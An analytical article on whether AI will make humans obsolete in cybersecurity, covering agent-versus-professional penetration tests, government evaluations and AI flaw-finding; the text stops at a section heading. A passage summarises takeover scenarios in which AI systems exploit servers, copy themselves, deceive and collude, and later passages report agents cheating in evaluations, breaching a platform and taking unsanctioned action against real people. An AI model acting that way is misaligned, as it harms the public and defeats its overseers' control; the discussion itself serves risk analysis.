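# Whether AI Will Make Humans Obsolete in Security: Arguments and Evidence

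## The claim, its versions and the argument for it

The question of whether artificial intelligence (AI) will make humans obsolete in security concerns the work of protecting computer systems and, by extension, decisions about war and public safety. People who expect obsolescence think AI systems will become so much better and faster than people at finding weaknesses, attacking, repairing and making decisions that people will no longer contribute anything useful. They expect this to happen first in computer defence, because the work consists largely of reading code, running commands and interpreting records, none of which requires a body.

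Machines have competed at this work since at least 2016, when DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held its Cyber Grand Challenge for automated hacking systems. The present dispute is about AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a command line or browser. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron published on Schneier on Security, described what such agents had done that summer. The company XBOW's agent took first place on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a marketplace for reports of software flaws, after submitting more than 1,000 reports in a few months. Seven teams in a later DARPA contest found 54 flaws in four hours of computing time. The essay concluded that agents already rivalled elite human hackers and sometimes beat them, though the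 most skilled people would probably remain better for a while.

### One flaw from discovery to clean-up

In an invented example, a small company sells a program that hospitals use to view X-ray images. Every image file starts with a number giving the picture's size. The program sets aside that much memory and then copies in the whole file, but the programmer forgot to make it check that the number is correct. A file longer than its stated size therefore spills into neighbouring memory and can change what the program does next. This is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or a system that an attacker could use. A second person reviewed the code and missed the mistake.

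Six years later a criminal reads the code and notices the flaw. It is now a zero-day, a vulnerability that has no fix when attackers or researchers find it. A penetration test, an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses, might have found it earlier, but no hospital paid for one. To use the flaw, the criminal still has to write an exploit, a working method or program that takes advantage of the vulnerability. In this case it is an image file whose surplus bytes make the viewer run the criminal's commands. The criminal then chooses which hospital to attack, what to steal and how much ransom to ask, and sends the file to a radiology department as a referral. A clerk opens it, and from that computer the criminal collects passwords and reaches the server with the patient records.

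The hospital has a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems, sorts alerts and responds to attacks. At two in the morning an alert shows the radiology computer sending data to an unfamiliar address. An analyst has to decide whether this is an attack or a consultant working late from abroad, and rings the department to ask. Software could cut off the records server at once, but surgeons may need those records. The hospital therefore uses a human approval step, which makes an automated system wait for a person's consent before it acts. The duty manager knows that no operation is under way, and agrees. Staff then begin incident response, the work of investigating, containing and recovering from a break-in. They trace the criminal's path, change passwords, restore damaged files and notify patients.

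Meanwhile a programmer at the software company writes a patch, a software change that removes the vulnerability, and a tester makes sure that old images still open. The patch protects only the systems where someone installs it. A second hospital, afraid that the patch will disrupt its scanners, waits three months, and the criminal uses the same file to break in there.

In this story, finding the flaw, writing the exploit and drafting the patch take skill with code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, found particularly strong evidence that AI systems help discover vulnerabilities. The analyst's phone call and the manager's consent depend instead on knowledge of the hospital and the right to decide for it. An argument that AI will make humans obsolete in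 security has to cover these contributions as well as the technical ones.

### Four claims that run together

The weakest version of the claim is that AI outperforms people, meaning that AI alone does better than a person alone at some task. If an agent finds the image flaw in an hour and a good researcher needs a month, the agent has outperformed the researcher, though the two together may still do better than either alone.

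Another version of the claim is that AI replaces security workers in their jobs. Headcounts are poor evidence of whether those workers are useful. An employer can dismiss analysts who prevent more loss than their salaries cost, because the accounts show the salaries but not the prevented losses. It can also keep analysts who prevent nothing, because an insurer requires them.

The dispute centres on the version of the claim in which adding a person no longer helps. This version has no established technical name, but people can be called "security-obsolete" at a task when adding a person to the best available AI system no longer reduces expected losses by more than the person costs.

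Finally, people may lose the authority to decide, either because the system stops asking for consent or because consent becomes a formality. This can happen even when their judgement is still useful. The hospital might abolish the manager's approval at night because nobody answers the phone, even though the manager's knowledge of the operating theatres would have prevented harm. People may also keep authority when an AI system would decide better. A parliament might keep the decision to go to war, for example, because voters can remove its members.

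Writers on both sides switch between versions of the claim. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) makes some of the boldest claims about performance in the recent literature, yet it says that people remain just as important, though in a different way, when they move from acting to supervising. Performance figures cannot establish whether that supervision reduces losses.

### A test for obsolescence

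The definition translates into an inequality. Let L stand for expected loss: take each thing that might go wrong in a year, multiply its probability (or the number of times it happens) by the damage, and add up the results. People are security-obsolete at a task when

L(AI) − L(AI + person) < cost of the person.

Suppose a hospital must choose between letting an AI system respond to alerts alone and having an analyst approve each response. The figures here are invented. A serious break-in costs £10 million, a needless shutdown of a working system costs £20,000, and the analyst costs £80,000 a year. The analyst prevents most needless shutdowns but slows the response to real attacks, which slightly raises the yearly chance of a break-in.

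| Expected yearly loss (invented figures) | AI alone | AI + analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins | 4% × £10m = £400,000 | 4.5% × £10m = £450,000 |
| Needless shutdowns | 10 × £20,000 = £200,000 | 3 × £20,000 = £60,000 |
| Total | £600,000 | £510,000 |

The analyst saves £90,000 and costs £80,000, so the hospital should keep the post. Suppose the AI system then improves until it causes four needless shutdowns a year alone and one with the analyst. The totals become £480,000 and £470,000, so the analyst now saves only £10,000, less than the post costs, and is security-obsolete at this task. An analyst working without AI might have allowed losses of £2 million in both years, so AI outperformed the analyst even in the year when the analyst was worth employing.

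Whether a human post is worth its salary depends on the stakes. A person who lowers the annual chance of a £1 billion disaster by one in ten thousand saves £100,000 a year on average, which easily justifies the same salary. But if waiting for that person raises the chance by one in ten thousand, the post costs an average of £100,000 a year on top of the salary.

How much work humans do matters, as well as whether they do any. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) argues that the usual advice to balance automation with oversight can't be refuted because it never specifies an amount. The paper's own model gives analysts a limited capacity and predicts that attack detection is highest when they review some but not all of the alerts the AI flags. This prediction fits the inequality, since the first hour of review can be worth the time even if the hundredth does harm.

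The test is hard to apply for two reasons. First, someone has to decide what counts as a loss, for instance whether a day without patient records is worse than a leak of them, and the comparison leaves out that person's contribution. Second, the difference is hard to measure. To tell a 4% yearly break-in rate from a 4.5% one with ordinary statistical confidence, a researcher would need about 25,000 hospital-years of records on each side. There is also no agreed substitute for the test. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from the National Academies, the main scientific advisers to the US government, found no widely accepted framework for evaluating how well AI systems attack or defend. The existing evidence comes from contests, benchmarks, staged attacks and incident reports, which measure things close to the quantity in the test but not the quantity itself.

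### The argument for obsolescence

Put in order, the case runs as follows.

1. AI systems match expert skill at finding, exploiting and repairing flaws.
2. That skill costs less than human skill, and whoever holds the model can copy it.
3. Attacks therefore become too fast and too many for people to handle.
4. People cannot check or improve what AI defenders do.
5. So people add nothing to security that is worth their cost.

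The premise about skill rests on results such as XBOW's. Evidence against it would be a kind of flaw that good human testers keep finding, or a kind of target they keep breaking into, while the best agents keep failing under equal conditions. Bengio and colleagues give an example from 2025, in which one AI system placed in the top 3% of a hacking contest at high-school level but solved nothing in a professional one. Such a gap is weak evidence if the next model closes it, so a sceptic needs one that lasts through several generations of models. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) also argues that an agent can be an effective attacker without being an expert hacker, since it can work through the many niche and custom-built systems that nobody used to find worth the effort. So even if the skill premise failed, part of the premise about attack volume would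 still hold.

On cost, the October 2025 essay on Schneier on Security expected AI to turn rare expertise into a commodity, and *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* puts the marginal cost of that expertise near zero. Both claims concern the cost of producing an answer. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes the work of checking one: a language model can write a plausible but false report of a flaw in seconds, and a human expert then spends hours or days finding out that it is false. The premise would fail if human labour still made up most of the total cost, per flaw, of confirming the flaw, repairing it and installing the fix. A full account of that cost would also show which work is most expensive, and it may not be the discovery work that AI has made cheap.

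*Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* repeats a figure from earlier research that AI works 3,600 times faster than people, which means an agent does in one second what takes a person an hour. The National Academies give a better reason to take the speed premise seriously, because theirs does not depend on one ratio. AI compresses an attacker's work, such as scouting a target or writing a deceptive message, into fewer steps, but much of a defender's work can't be compressed this way because teams have to coordinate and a hasty change can take down the system it was meant to protect. Defenders can also stop an attack by preparing for it, however, and a hospital that has already installed the patch doesn't need to react quickly. The premise fails if measures taken in advance stop most fast attacks, or if attackers turn out to depend on something that AI does not speed up. The attack wave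 of autumn 2026 has made this an active dispute.

The argument depends most on the premise about checking, which has the least support and does not follow from the other premises. A weaker player can often verify a stronger one's work. In security, for example, a person can confirm that an exploit works by running it on a test machine. A patch is harder to judge, because it must remove the flaw and leave everything else intact, including uses of the program that its makers never wrote down. Generative AI systems also lack what the National Academies call behavioural guarantees, so nobody can fully predict what they will do. This makes human checking difficult, but it is also the best reason to want it. The premise would be refuted by a controlled comparison in which AI with a person loses less than AI alone, by more than the person's cost. Researchers have begun to run comparisons of people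 and AI working together, with mixed results.

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion also assumes that people contribute only skill, speed and checking. The analyst who rang the radiology department contributed something else. The security blog rud.is lists four capabilities that its author thinks only people have, starting with judgement under uncertainty when the consequences are real. It also gives the profession perhaps 18 months to work out what belongs on such lists. One lasting example of such a capability would refute the claim that people add nothing anywhere in security, but not the narrower claim that they add nothing to, say, the search for memory flaws. Extending the conclusion from computer security to decisions about force is harder still to justify, because the losses are larger and the right to decide matters for its own sake.

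### How researchers frame the question

Much of the literature concerns the offence-defence balance, which compares how much an attacker must spend to succeed with how much a defender must spend to prevent it. The National Academies expect AI to favour attackers in the near term and think it may favour defenders later, because defenders can see inside their own systems and have AI examine them continuously. Schneier reached a similar view in his essay *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (Schneier on Security, May 2026). Finding and exploiting a flaw seems easier than finding and fixing it, and many systems never receive patches, but software that AI has checked and fixed before release should eventually give defenders the advantage. Neither forecast settles how many people the winning side will employ, since defenders could win with no human staff or lose with many. The overall balance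 also hides differences between defenders. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes "trailing-edge" organisations, poorly funded bodies with old systems, which face attackers with AI but cannot absorb AI defences themselves. People may therefore stay useful at a clinic that cannot run the best available system long after they have become obsolete at a bank.

Economists of security tend to start from the scarcity of expert labour. They argue that few people could find and use flaws, which limited both attackers and defenders, and that AI removes this limit. This explains well why attackers left obscure systems alone and why defenders want to automate. However, it assumes that expertise is a single skill, and the hospital story required several. Some of these become scarcer as AI improves, because someone must confirm and repair each flaw a machine finds, then persuade customers to install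 the repair.

Practitioners more often talk of machine speed. At a closed roundtable reported by ATARC (2026), participants from government, industry and research broadly agreed that "machine-speed threats increasingly require machine-assisted defense". They also thought success would depend more on governance and sustained human judgement than on the sophistication of models. The two positions are compatible if people exercise that judgement before an attack, by setting the rules under which the machine acts. People who talk of speed tend to overlook this possibility because they think of the human contribution as a reaction. Defenders also have a reason to be slow, since an automated response could disrupt the services it is meant to protect. *Evaluating autonomous self-healing against persistent cyber-attacks* (2026) reports that this fear has long made security teams reluctant to let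 software act alone.

The remaining frame is whether a person is in the loop. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) separates "uplift", in which AI helps a human attacker, from "autonomy", in which AI is the main operator throughout. The distinction is useful for tracking what AI can do, but it covers only whether a person is present, not how much they affect the outcome. A manager who approves every request within two seconds counts as in the loop. Shares of effort mislead in a similar way. In a case from November 2025 that Bengio and colleagues cite, an AI developer reported that its models had carried out 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decision points. The remaining 10–20% may have mattered very little, or the operation may have depended on it.

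### The link to catastrophic risk

If people add nothing to computer defence, only other AI systems can protect the computers a society depends on from a hostile AI system. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on his blog Cold Takes in 2022, is an early statement of why that might matter. Karnofsky used "defeat" to mean that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Earlier writers had argued that this danger would come from AI far more intelligent than humans, but Karnofsky argued that human-level AI would be enough, given enough copies. He assumes that training the first such system takes 10^30 computing operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The operations used in training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. This means the computers that trained the system could run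 several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

The scenarios that follow depend heavily on weak computer security. In one, AI systems find holes in their own company's servers and use them to fake ordinary activity while they pursue something else. In another, where AI has been kept scarce, a single system breaks into enough servers to copy itself. AI systems could conceivably take over human weapons if they greatly outnumbered cybersecurity workers and could coordinate with the AI systems supposedly helping those workers. Karnofsky answered the objection that humans could switch off the servers by arguing that a large population of AI systems would probably first secure some property of its own, through human allies or deception. He also considered the objection that many companies and governments would have AI and so hold one another in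 check, and answered that this fails if the AI systems side with each other.

The essay assumes hostile goals and coordination, so it supports only a conditional conclusion: if AI systems turned on people together, they could win. Its arithmetic gives defenders as many copies as attackers, so the outcome depends on whether the defending copies stay loyal and whether people could tell if they did not. This is the earlier premise about checking, with far higher stakes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds a route that needs no hostile intent. Automated attack and automated response can interact faster than people deliberate, and a shared vulnerability could spread the damage to essential services over a wide area. The paper argues that the likelihood of this has to be established for each deployment.

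The official assessment of February 2026 was more restrained. Bengio and colleagues found that cyber operations still mostly involved people working with AI, and that nobody had reported a real-world attack that AI carried out from start to finish. They found the offence-defence balance uncertain and said it would depend partly on choices about access to models, research funding and standards. They also noted that defenders are at a disadvantage because hospitals and power companies need assurance that an AI tool is reliable before they adopt it, which no standard method provides, while attackers can do without that assurance.

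In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced its study of the breach that September in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel uses "loss of control" for any case in which people have no dependable way to steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. It did not predict a severe case, but it concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable agents, which may hide their activity and plan around safeguards. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) objects that the panel presented a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. The panel accepts that the people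 responsible had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. To that extent, the breach counts against the claim that humans are obsolete in security, because people left undone work that would have helped.

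## AI agents and professional testers on the same network

The premise that AI matches expert skill is easiest to test when people and machines attack the same systems under the same rules. An early test followed DARPA's all-machine Cyber Grand Challenge in August 2016. The winner, a system called Mayhem from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, became the first machine invited to the capture-the-flag contest at the DEF CON hacking convention (DARPA, 2016). In capture-the-flag contests, players usually break into deliberately flawed software to collect hidden strings of text called "flags". That year, each team also patched its own copies of the software while attacking everyone else's.

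Mayhem came last of 15 teams. It scored 72,047 points, far below the winners' 113,555 but within 2% of the team just above it. LegitBS (2016), which ran the contest, noted that Mayhem had pulled ahead of human teams many times during the game. The rules helped it, though. LegitBS's *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* reports that the organisers replaced the usual variety of challenges with programs in the Cyber Grand Challenge format and gave every team the scoring interface from DARPA's tournament. The AI Cyber Challenge that DARPA finished in 2025 again had no human players, so a better comparison with people comes from a university.

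### The ARTEMIS study

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, used the working computer science network of a large research university instead of a game. The network had about 8,000 machines on 12 subnets, or separate sections. Testers could reach seven subnets from the internet and five only through the university's private connection. The university maintained the network, scanning for flaws every month and setting deadlines for fixing them. Each tester received an account with a student's permissions.

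The study recruited ten security professionals, paid each of them $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours' work within four days. It compared them with six existing agent set-ups and a new agent called ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model keeps a task list and starts sub-agents (up to eight at once in this study) with instructions written for each job. A separate module tries to reproduce every flaw before submitting it. One version of ARTEMIS used OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout, while the other used a mixture of models as supervisor and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted.

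Each valid flaw earned points for difficulty and for severity. If D is a rating of how hard the flaw was to detect, E a rating of how hard it was to exploit, and W the weight for severity, then

points = D + E + W if the tester exploited the flaw,

points = D − 0.2E + W if the tester only confirmed that it existed.

W was 8 for a critical flaw, 5 for high severity, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for an informational finding. One critical flaw was that a Dell device for managing servers remotely still accepted its factory password. D and E were both 3 for this flaw, so a tester who logged in earned 14 points and one who only confirmed the problem earned 10.4. Invalid reports earned no points and carried no penalty.

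A professional came first with 111.4 points. The mixed-model version of ARTEMIS came second with 95.2, ahead of the other nine professionals, and the GPT-5 version came seventh with 53.2, ahead of five of them. Among the existing agents, OpenAI's Codex came 11th and two versions of the research agent CyAgent took the last two places. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task and Incalmo stalled while scouting the network, so none of the three found anything.

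The software around a model made a large difference to its score on the network. GPT-5 scored 53.2 with ARTEMIS, 38.6 with Codex and 19.4 with CyAgent. But on Cybench, a standard set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5 solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a gap Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. Puzzle scores can therefore poorly predict how an agent will perform on a real network.

ARTEMIS made more false reports than the professionals did. The professionals submitted 71 reports, of which one was invalid and one was a duplicate. The mixed-model version of ARTEMIS had 9 valid reports out of 11, and the GPT-5 version had 6 out of 11. In one case, the agent reported that default passwords had worked because the server replied "200 OK", the standard code for success. The server had actually sent it back to the login page, which anyone looking at the screen would have noticed.

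The agent's other main difficulty was using graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten people found that they could take control of a Windows machine through TinyPilot, a device that shows a computer's display in a web browser. ARTEMIS, which worked through text commands, found minor misconfigurations in TinyPilot, submitted them and moved on. Working through text commands did help ARTEMIS get into an old Dell controller that none of the people got into. The controller's encryption was so outdated that modern browsers refused to load its page, and the people gave up. Both versions of ARTEMIS used a command-line tool that could skip the security check.

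Lin and colleagues later gave the agent hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. They concluded that it had more trouble recognising a promising flaw than carrying out the attack. They also expected agents that can operate a graphical screen to overcome many of the problems they saw, and OpenAI alone has released several stronger models since. These results from 2025 models therefore don't show that agents in late 2026 still make false reports or have trouble with screens.

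The mixed-model version of the agent, which came second, cost $59 an hour in fees for using the models, about the same as the study's figure of $60 for a professional. The GPT-5 version cost $18.21 an hour, but it came seventh and almost half its reports were wrong. This Machine Kills AI's *Journal Club* (2025), a blog review of the study, complained that some news outlets had attached the $18 price to the second-place result. Neither version's price includes the researcher who watched each session, ready to stop it, or the university employee who monitored the network.

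### How far to trust the ranking

The scoring rule deliberately rewarded difficult attacks, whereas ordinary penetration tests favour flaws that are easy to exploit. A client might reasonably prefer the ordinary approach, since criminals will try the easy flaws first. *This Machine Kills AI* rescored the results by awarding points for severity, deducting points for complexity, and reducing the total score for wrong reports.

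| Tester | Valid reports | Severity points | Place in Lin and colleagues | Place in This Machine Kills AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional 1 | 13 of 13 | 44 | 1 | 6 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 of 11 | 54 | 2 | 5 |
| Professional 2 | 8 of 8 | 45 | 3 | 2 |
| Professional 4 | 13 of 13 | 64 | 4 | 1 |
| Professional 5 | 7 of 7 | 41 | 5 | 4 |
| Professional 3 | 7 of 7 | 39 | 6 | 3 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 29 | 7 | 11 |

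The blog's scoring rule is as debatable as the original, but the mixed-model ARTEMIS beats at least six of the ten professionals under both. It also comes second on severity points alone, with 54. Multiplying those points by its share of valid reports lowers its score to 44, still about level with two of the strongest professionals. The GPT-5 version's ranking is much less certain.

The small number of runs and participants is a more serious problem than the scoring. Each version of ARTEMIS had one scored run, and the ten professionals were volunteers. Even if they had been a random sample of the profession, beating nine of them would be consistent with outperforming anywhere from about 55% to almost 100% of professionals, and luck in the agent's single run adds uncertainty. Lin and colleagues acknowledged having too few participants for meaningful significance tests. They also noted that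 the winner had done a good deal of scouting before receiving the study's computer.

Most penetration tests last one or two weeks, and it is hard to say whether a longer contest would have favoured the professionals or ARTEMIS. The best professionals tended to probe further after a first break-in, which takes time. But ARTEMIS can work through the night and follow several leads at once, whereas one professional noted a vulnerable directory server and never went back to it.

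The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The ranking therefore gives little indication of who could have broken in unnoticed, and avoiding detection is a large part of a real attacker's skill.

### Results from 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, has since run stronger agents on simulated company networks. One of these networks, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps to get from first scouting to full control. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

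A newer version of the same model soon completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported these results in May. It also compared models with people on narrower tasks, using measured or estimated times for human experts. Six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Both simulated networks were small and undefended, and the agent already had access when it started.

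AISI then spent five months on a harder network, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive research. It had stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 of its completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

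Twelve successes in a row are much better evidence of reliability than ARTEMIS's single run. They also show how quickly models can improve, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time, had come out only in July. But Zero Energy had no active security team either, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists further limits. The network had no cloud systems or real users, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a set-up error gave the models more internal access at the start than intended. Some press coverage compared the fastest run, which took just over five hours, with the five months spent building the network. As Thesis9 points out, this compares breaking into a network with building one, so it does not rank the models against human attackers. Success rates on such tests also need checking against what the agent did, because AISI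 reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

AI has had less impressive results in contests against humans. In 2025 Anthropic entered Claude in the qualifying round for DEF CON, and it solved nothing. At a contest for technology companies that June, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and reached fourth place, then solved only two more in two days and finished 39th of about 180 teams. Agents did better against a broader field. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* describes two tournaments in which they beat most of their human competitors.

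Elite human players were still ahead of an AI entrant at one major final in 2026. 유 (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, reported for the Korean outlet Newsway that the AI came 18th in the general division of the Codegate final in Seoul on 23–24 July. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra nearly four months later, so the Codegate result may not reflect what the best agents can do now.

### A forecast from 2024

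In February 2024, the security researcher Joseph Thacker predicted in *AI Hacking Agents Will Outperform Humans* that agents would overtake people, perhaps in five years or perhaps in 20. He argued that finding most flaws takes method and intuition rather than exceptional creativity, and that top hackers can write down much of their method for agents to apply at a scale no person can match.

Thacker expected people to keep an advantage for longer in two areas. One was attacks on new technology, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. The other was new kinds of attack on existing technology, such as request smuggling, which exploits differences in how web servers determine where one request ends and the next begins.

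The five-year forecast for ordinary penetration testing now looks too cautious, since the better version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of ten professionals in under two years. It is less clear whether the forecast about new kinds of attack is holding up. AISI described the two Astra models as doing "original and experimental security research" on Zero Energy. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen a model do on its networks before. This is a step towards the work Thacker thought would remain human, though finding a new way through one network is a smaller achievement than inventing a technique that works against thousands of websites.

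A separate test suggests that models' ability to find flaws was still limited in September 2026. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges in which a model must find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. That failure would support Thacker only if human researchers can solve the Elite challenges at a reasonable cost. AISI's and Irregular's results don't separate new technology from old, so they cannot settle whether people keep an edge with new technology.

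### Adding a professional to the agent

The better ARTEMIS configuration outperformed most of the professionals. But a ranking of individual scores does not show whether a professional is worth adding alongside the agent, because that depends on what the person would find that the agent would miss.

The tester who came ninth of ten scored 26.4 points, against 95.2 for the higher-scoring version of ARTEMIS. But the study's published list of findings shows that this tester reported the critical TinyPilot flaw, which ARTEMIS missed. As a rough estimate, adding even this tester at the study's $2,000 fee would have paid off if finding the flaw removed, for example, a 1% chance of a break-in costing more than $200,000. The professionals' findings also overlapped little. Together the ten found 49 different flaws, although nobody found more than 13, and most flaws were each reported by only one or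 two people.

The comparison should also consider spending the professional's fee on more AI. An hour of the better version of ARTEMIS cost about as much as an hour of a person's work, so the university could have bought a second run instead. That run would probably have missed the TinyPilot flaw too, because the agent would still have had trouble with graphical screens. A person is most valuable where the agent has a weakness that more runs would not fix, though a new model may fix it. Spending on extra computing has also become more worthwhile. AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) on its simulated networks and thought that more tokens would probably improve results further.

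GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record on Zero Energy matters more for attackers than for testers. On a network like that one, with automated security controls but no team responding to attacks, a person could do little to raise an attacker's success rate, although they might still help to choose targets or avoid detection elsewhere. A tester has a larger job, because an attacker needs only one way in and the defender wants to know about all the serious ones. The model's twelve successful break-ins do not show how many other routes into the network it missed.

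A person can also prevent harm that the agent would cause. ARTEMIS stayed within its permitted targets while a researcher watched. During a routine test in 2026, however, agents took what AISI called "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Stopping one such episode could matter more than finding another flaw. This is a reason to add a supervisor, but that person need not be an expert tester. Those who watched the agents in the ARTEMIS study were computer science students with some security experience.

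Direct evidence about people and agents working together is scarce. In February 2026, *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) presented itself as the first empirical study of AI assistance at a live, on-site hacking contest. At a larger contest that year, run by the training company Hack The Box, 17 of the top 25 entries used agents. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reported that AI-assisted teams solved challenges faster but the best human team solved more of them. The company's chief executive took this to mean that AI appears "alongside some of the strongest practitioners, not instead of them". That may be true, but strong teams may also be quicker to adopt new tools, and the comparison between people with and without AI doesn't cover agents working alone.

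AISI staff used frontier models for two weeks in 2026 to look for misconfigurations in their research platform, and fixed several real ones. This shows that staff and models can find real flaws together, but not that the models needed the staff. A better test would repeat the ARTEMIS study with current agents, pair some with a professional, give the others extra computing that costs the same as the professional, and count the serious flaws each group missed.

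## AI discovery of software flaws and the human work of fixing them

Penetration testers mostly look for weak points in one organisation's network, such as an unchanged factory password, while vulnerability researchers look for unknown flaws in software itself. One such flaw can affect everyone who runs the program. Thomas Ptacek, who had spent 15 years finding and exploiting flaws for a living, published *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* on 30 March 2026. He predicted that within months much high-impact research, "maybe even most of it", would consist of pointing an AI agent at a program's source code and asking for zero-days.

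### Why flaw-finding suits language models

Language models have learned from vast amounts of public code and published descriptions of almost every known type of flaw. To find a new flaw, a researcher finds where outside data enters a program, follows it through the code and looks for a step that mishandles it in a familiar way. In the invented X-ray viewer, the data is the image file and the mishandled step is the copy into memory. Ptacek thinks this kind of search is what models do best. An attempted exploit either works or fails, so an agent can check its own progress and keep trying all night. Ptacek estimated that only a fifth of researchers' work had been computer science, and compared the rest to solving huge jigsaw puzzles.

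Ptacek's main evidence came from Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, who used a simple procedure with the model Claude Opus 4.6. An agent searches the same program many times, starting from a different source file each time so that it explores different parts of the code. A separate run then tries to verify that each reported flaw is exploitable. Ptacek puts the procedure's success rate at almost 100%.

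Carlini's team at Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to find 500 high-severity flaws that people then validated. According to VentureBeat, the team concentrated on memory corruption, the kind of flaw in the X-ray viewer, because a crash is easy to confirm objectively. The model removed duplicates and ranked its findings before human researchers saw them, and outside professionals later helped validate the flaws and write patches. The 500 flaws are good evidence that AI can find memory errors, but weaker evidence that it can find flaws that cause no crash, such as a permission check that lets the wrong employee open a file. Carlini's procedure did find at least one serious flaw of another kind, in the publishing program Ghost, which let an outsider send commands to a website's database.

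Ptacek also argued that a shortage of expert attention had protected most software. Top researchers spent years learning how browsers draw fonts, because fonts gave them a way to attack browsers, and a reliable browser exploit is worth a lot of money. Few of them studied routers, printers or hospital databases, where a criminal could earn only a ransom. If AI agents are nearly free to run, attackers can examine all of these.

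### Replies from other researchers

Ptacek tested the forecast on unnamed veteran researchers. They all accepted its direction, but two thought Ptacek had overstated it. One, who works for a large software vendor, pointed to layered defences. A modern browser runs web pages in a sandbox, which limits what a hijacked page can reach, and the operating system adds further barriers, so an attacker who finds one flaw may need several more. This researcher also thought the field would come to favour people who could use formal methods (mathematical proofs about what a program can do) and specialised analysis tools. The other researcher expected agents to produce working zero-days in almost everything, but only as variations on published techniques. Experts have never written down many of their techniques, so a model may not have learned them.

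jericho.blog's *Vulnerability Research Isn’t Cooked; It’s Burned Beyond Recognition* answered both objections in April. Layered defences do matter for high-end memory flaws, but they do nothing when a website passes an outsider's commands straight to its database, as Ghost did. Most hacking doesn't need undocumented techniques either, because the old methods still work. The blog's author was more sceptical about timing. In a simple version of Carlini's procedure a couple of years earlier, ChatGPT had invented every flaw it reported, some of them in files that did not exist.

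That test used a much older model, and agents now work differently. The security researcher Mathias Payer explains in *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* that models in 2025 mostly read code and wrote reports without running anything, whereas current agents run the program and learn from the result. They look for a suspicious line, show that outside data can reach it, trigger the fault and try to get past the program's defences. Most false leads fail at one of these steps. Payer thinks this makes "tedious mitigations useless", meaning defences that mainly slow an attacker down. The vendor researcher's objection is stronger for defences that block an attack outright.

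Practitioners usually respond that finding flaws was never the main difficulty. The newsletter The Reformed Analyst argues that security teams already had more findings than they could use, and that AI shifts human work to checking and ranking findings and deciding what to do about them. This argument accepts that people are losing discovery work but disputes how much that matters. The newsletter also concedes that researchers will become obsolete if their work doesn't change, and that keeping people in the process slows repair.

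### Claude Mythos Preview as a test

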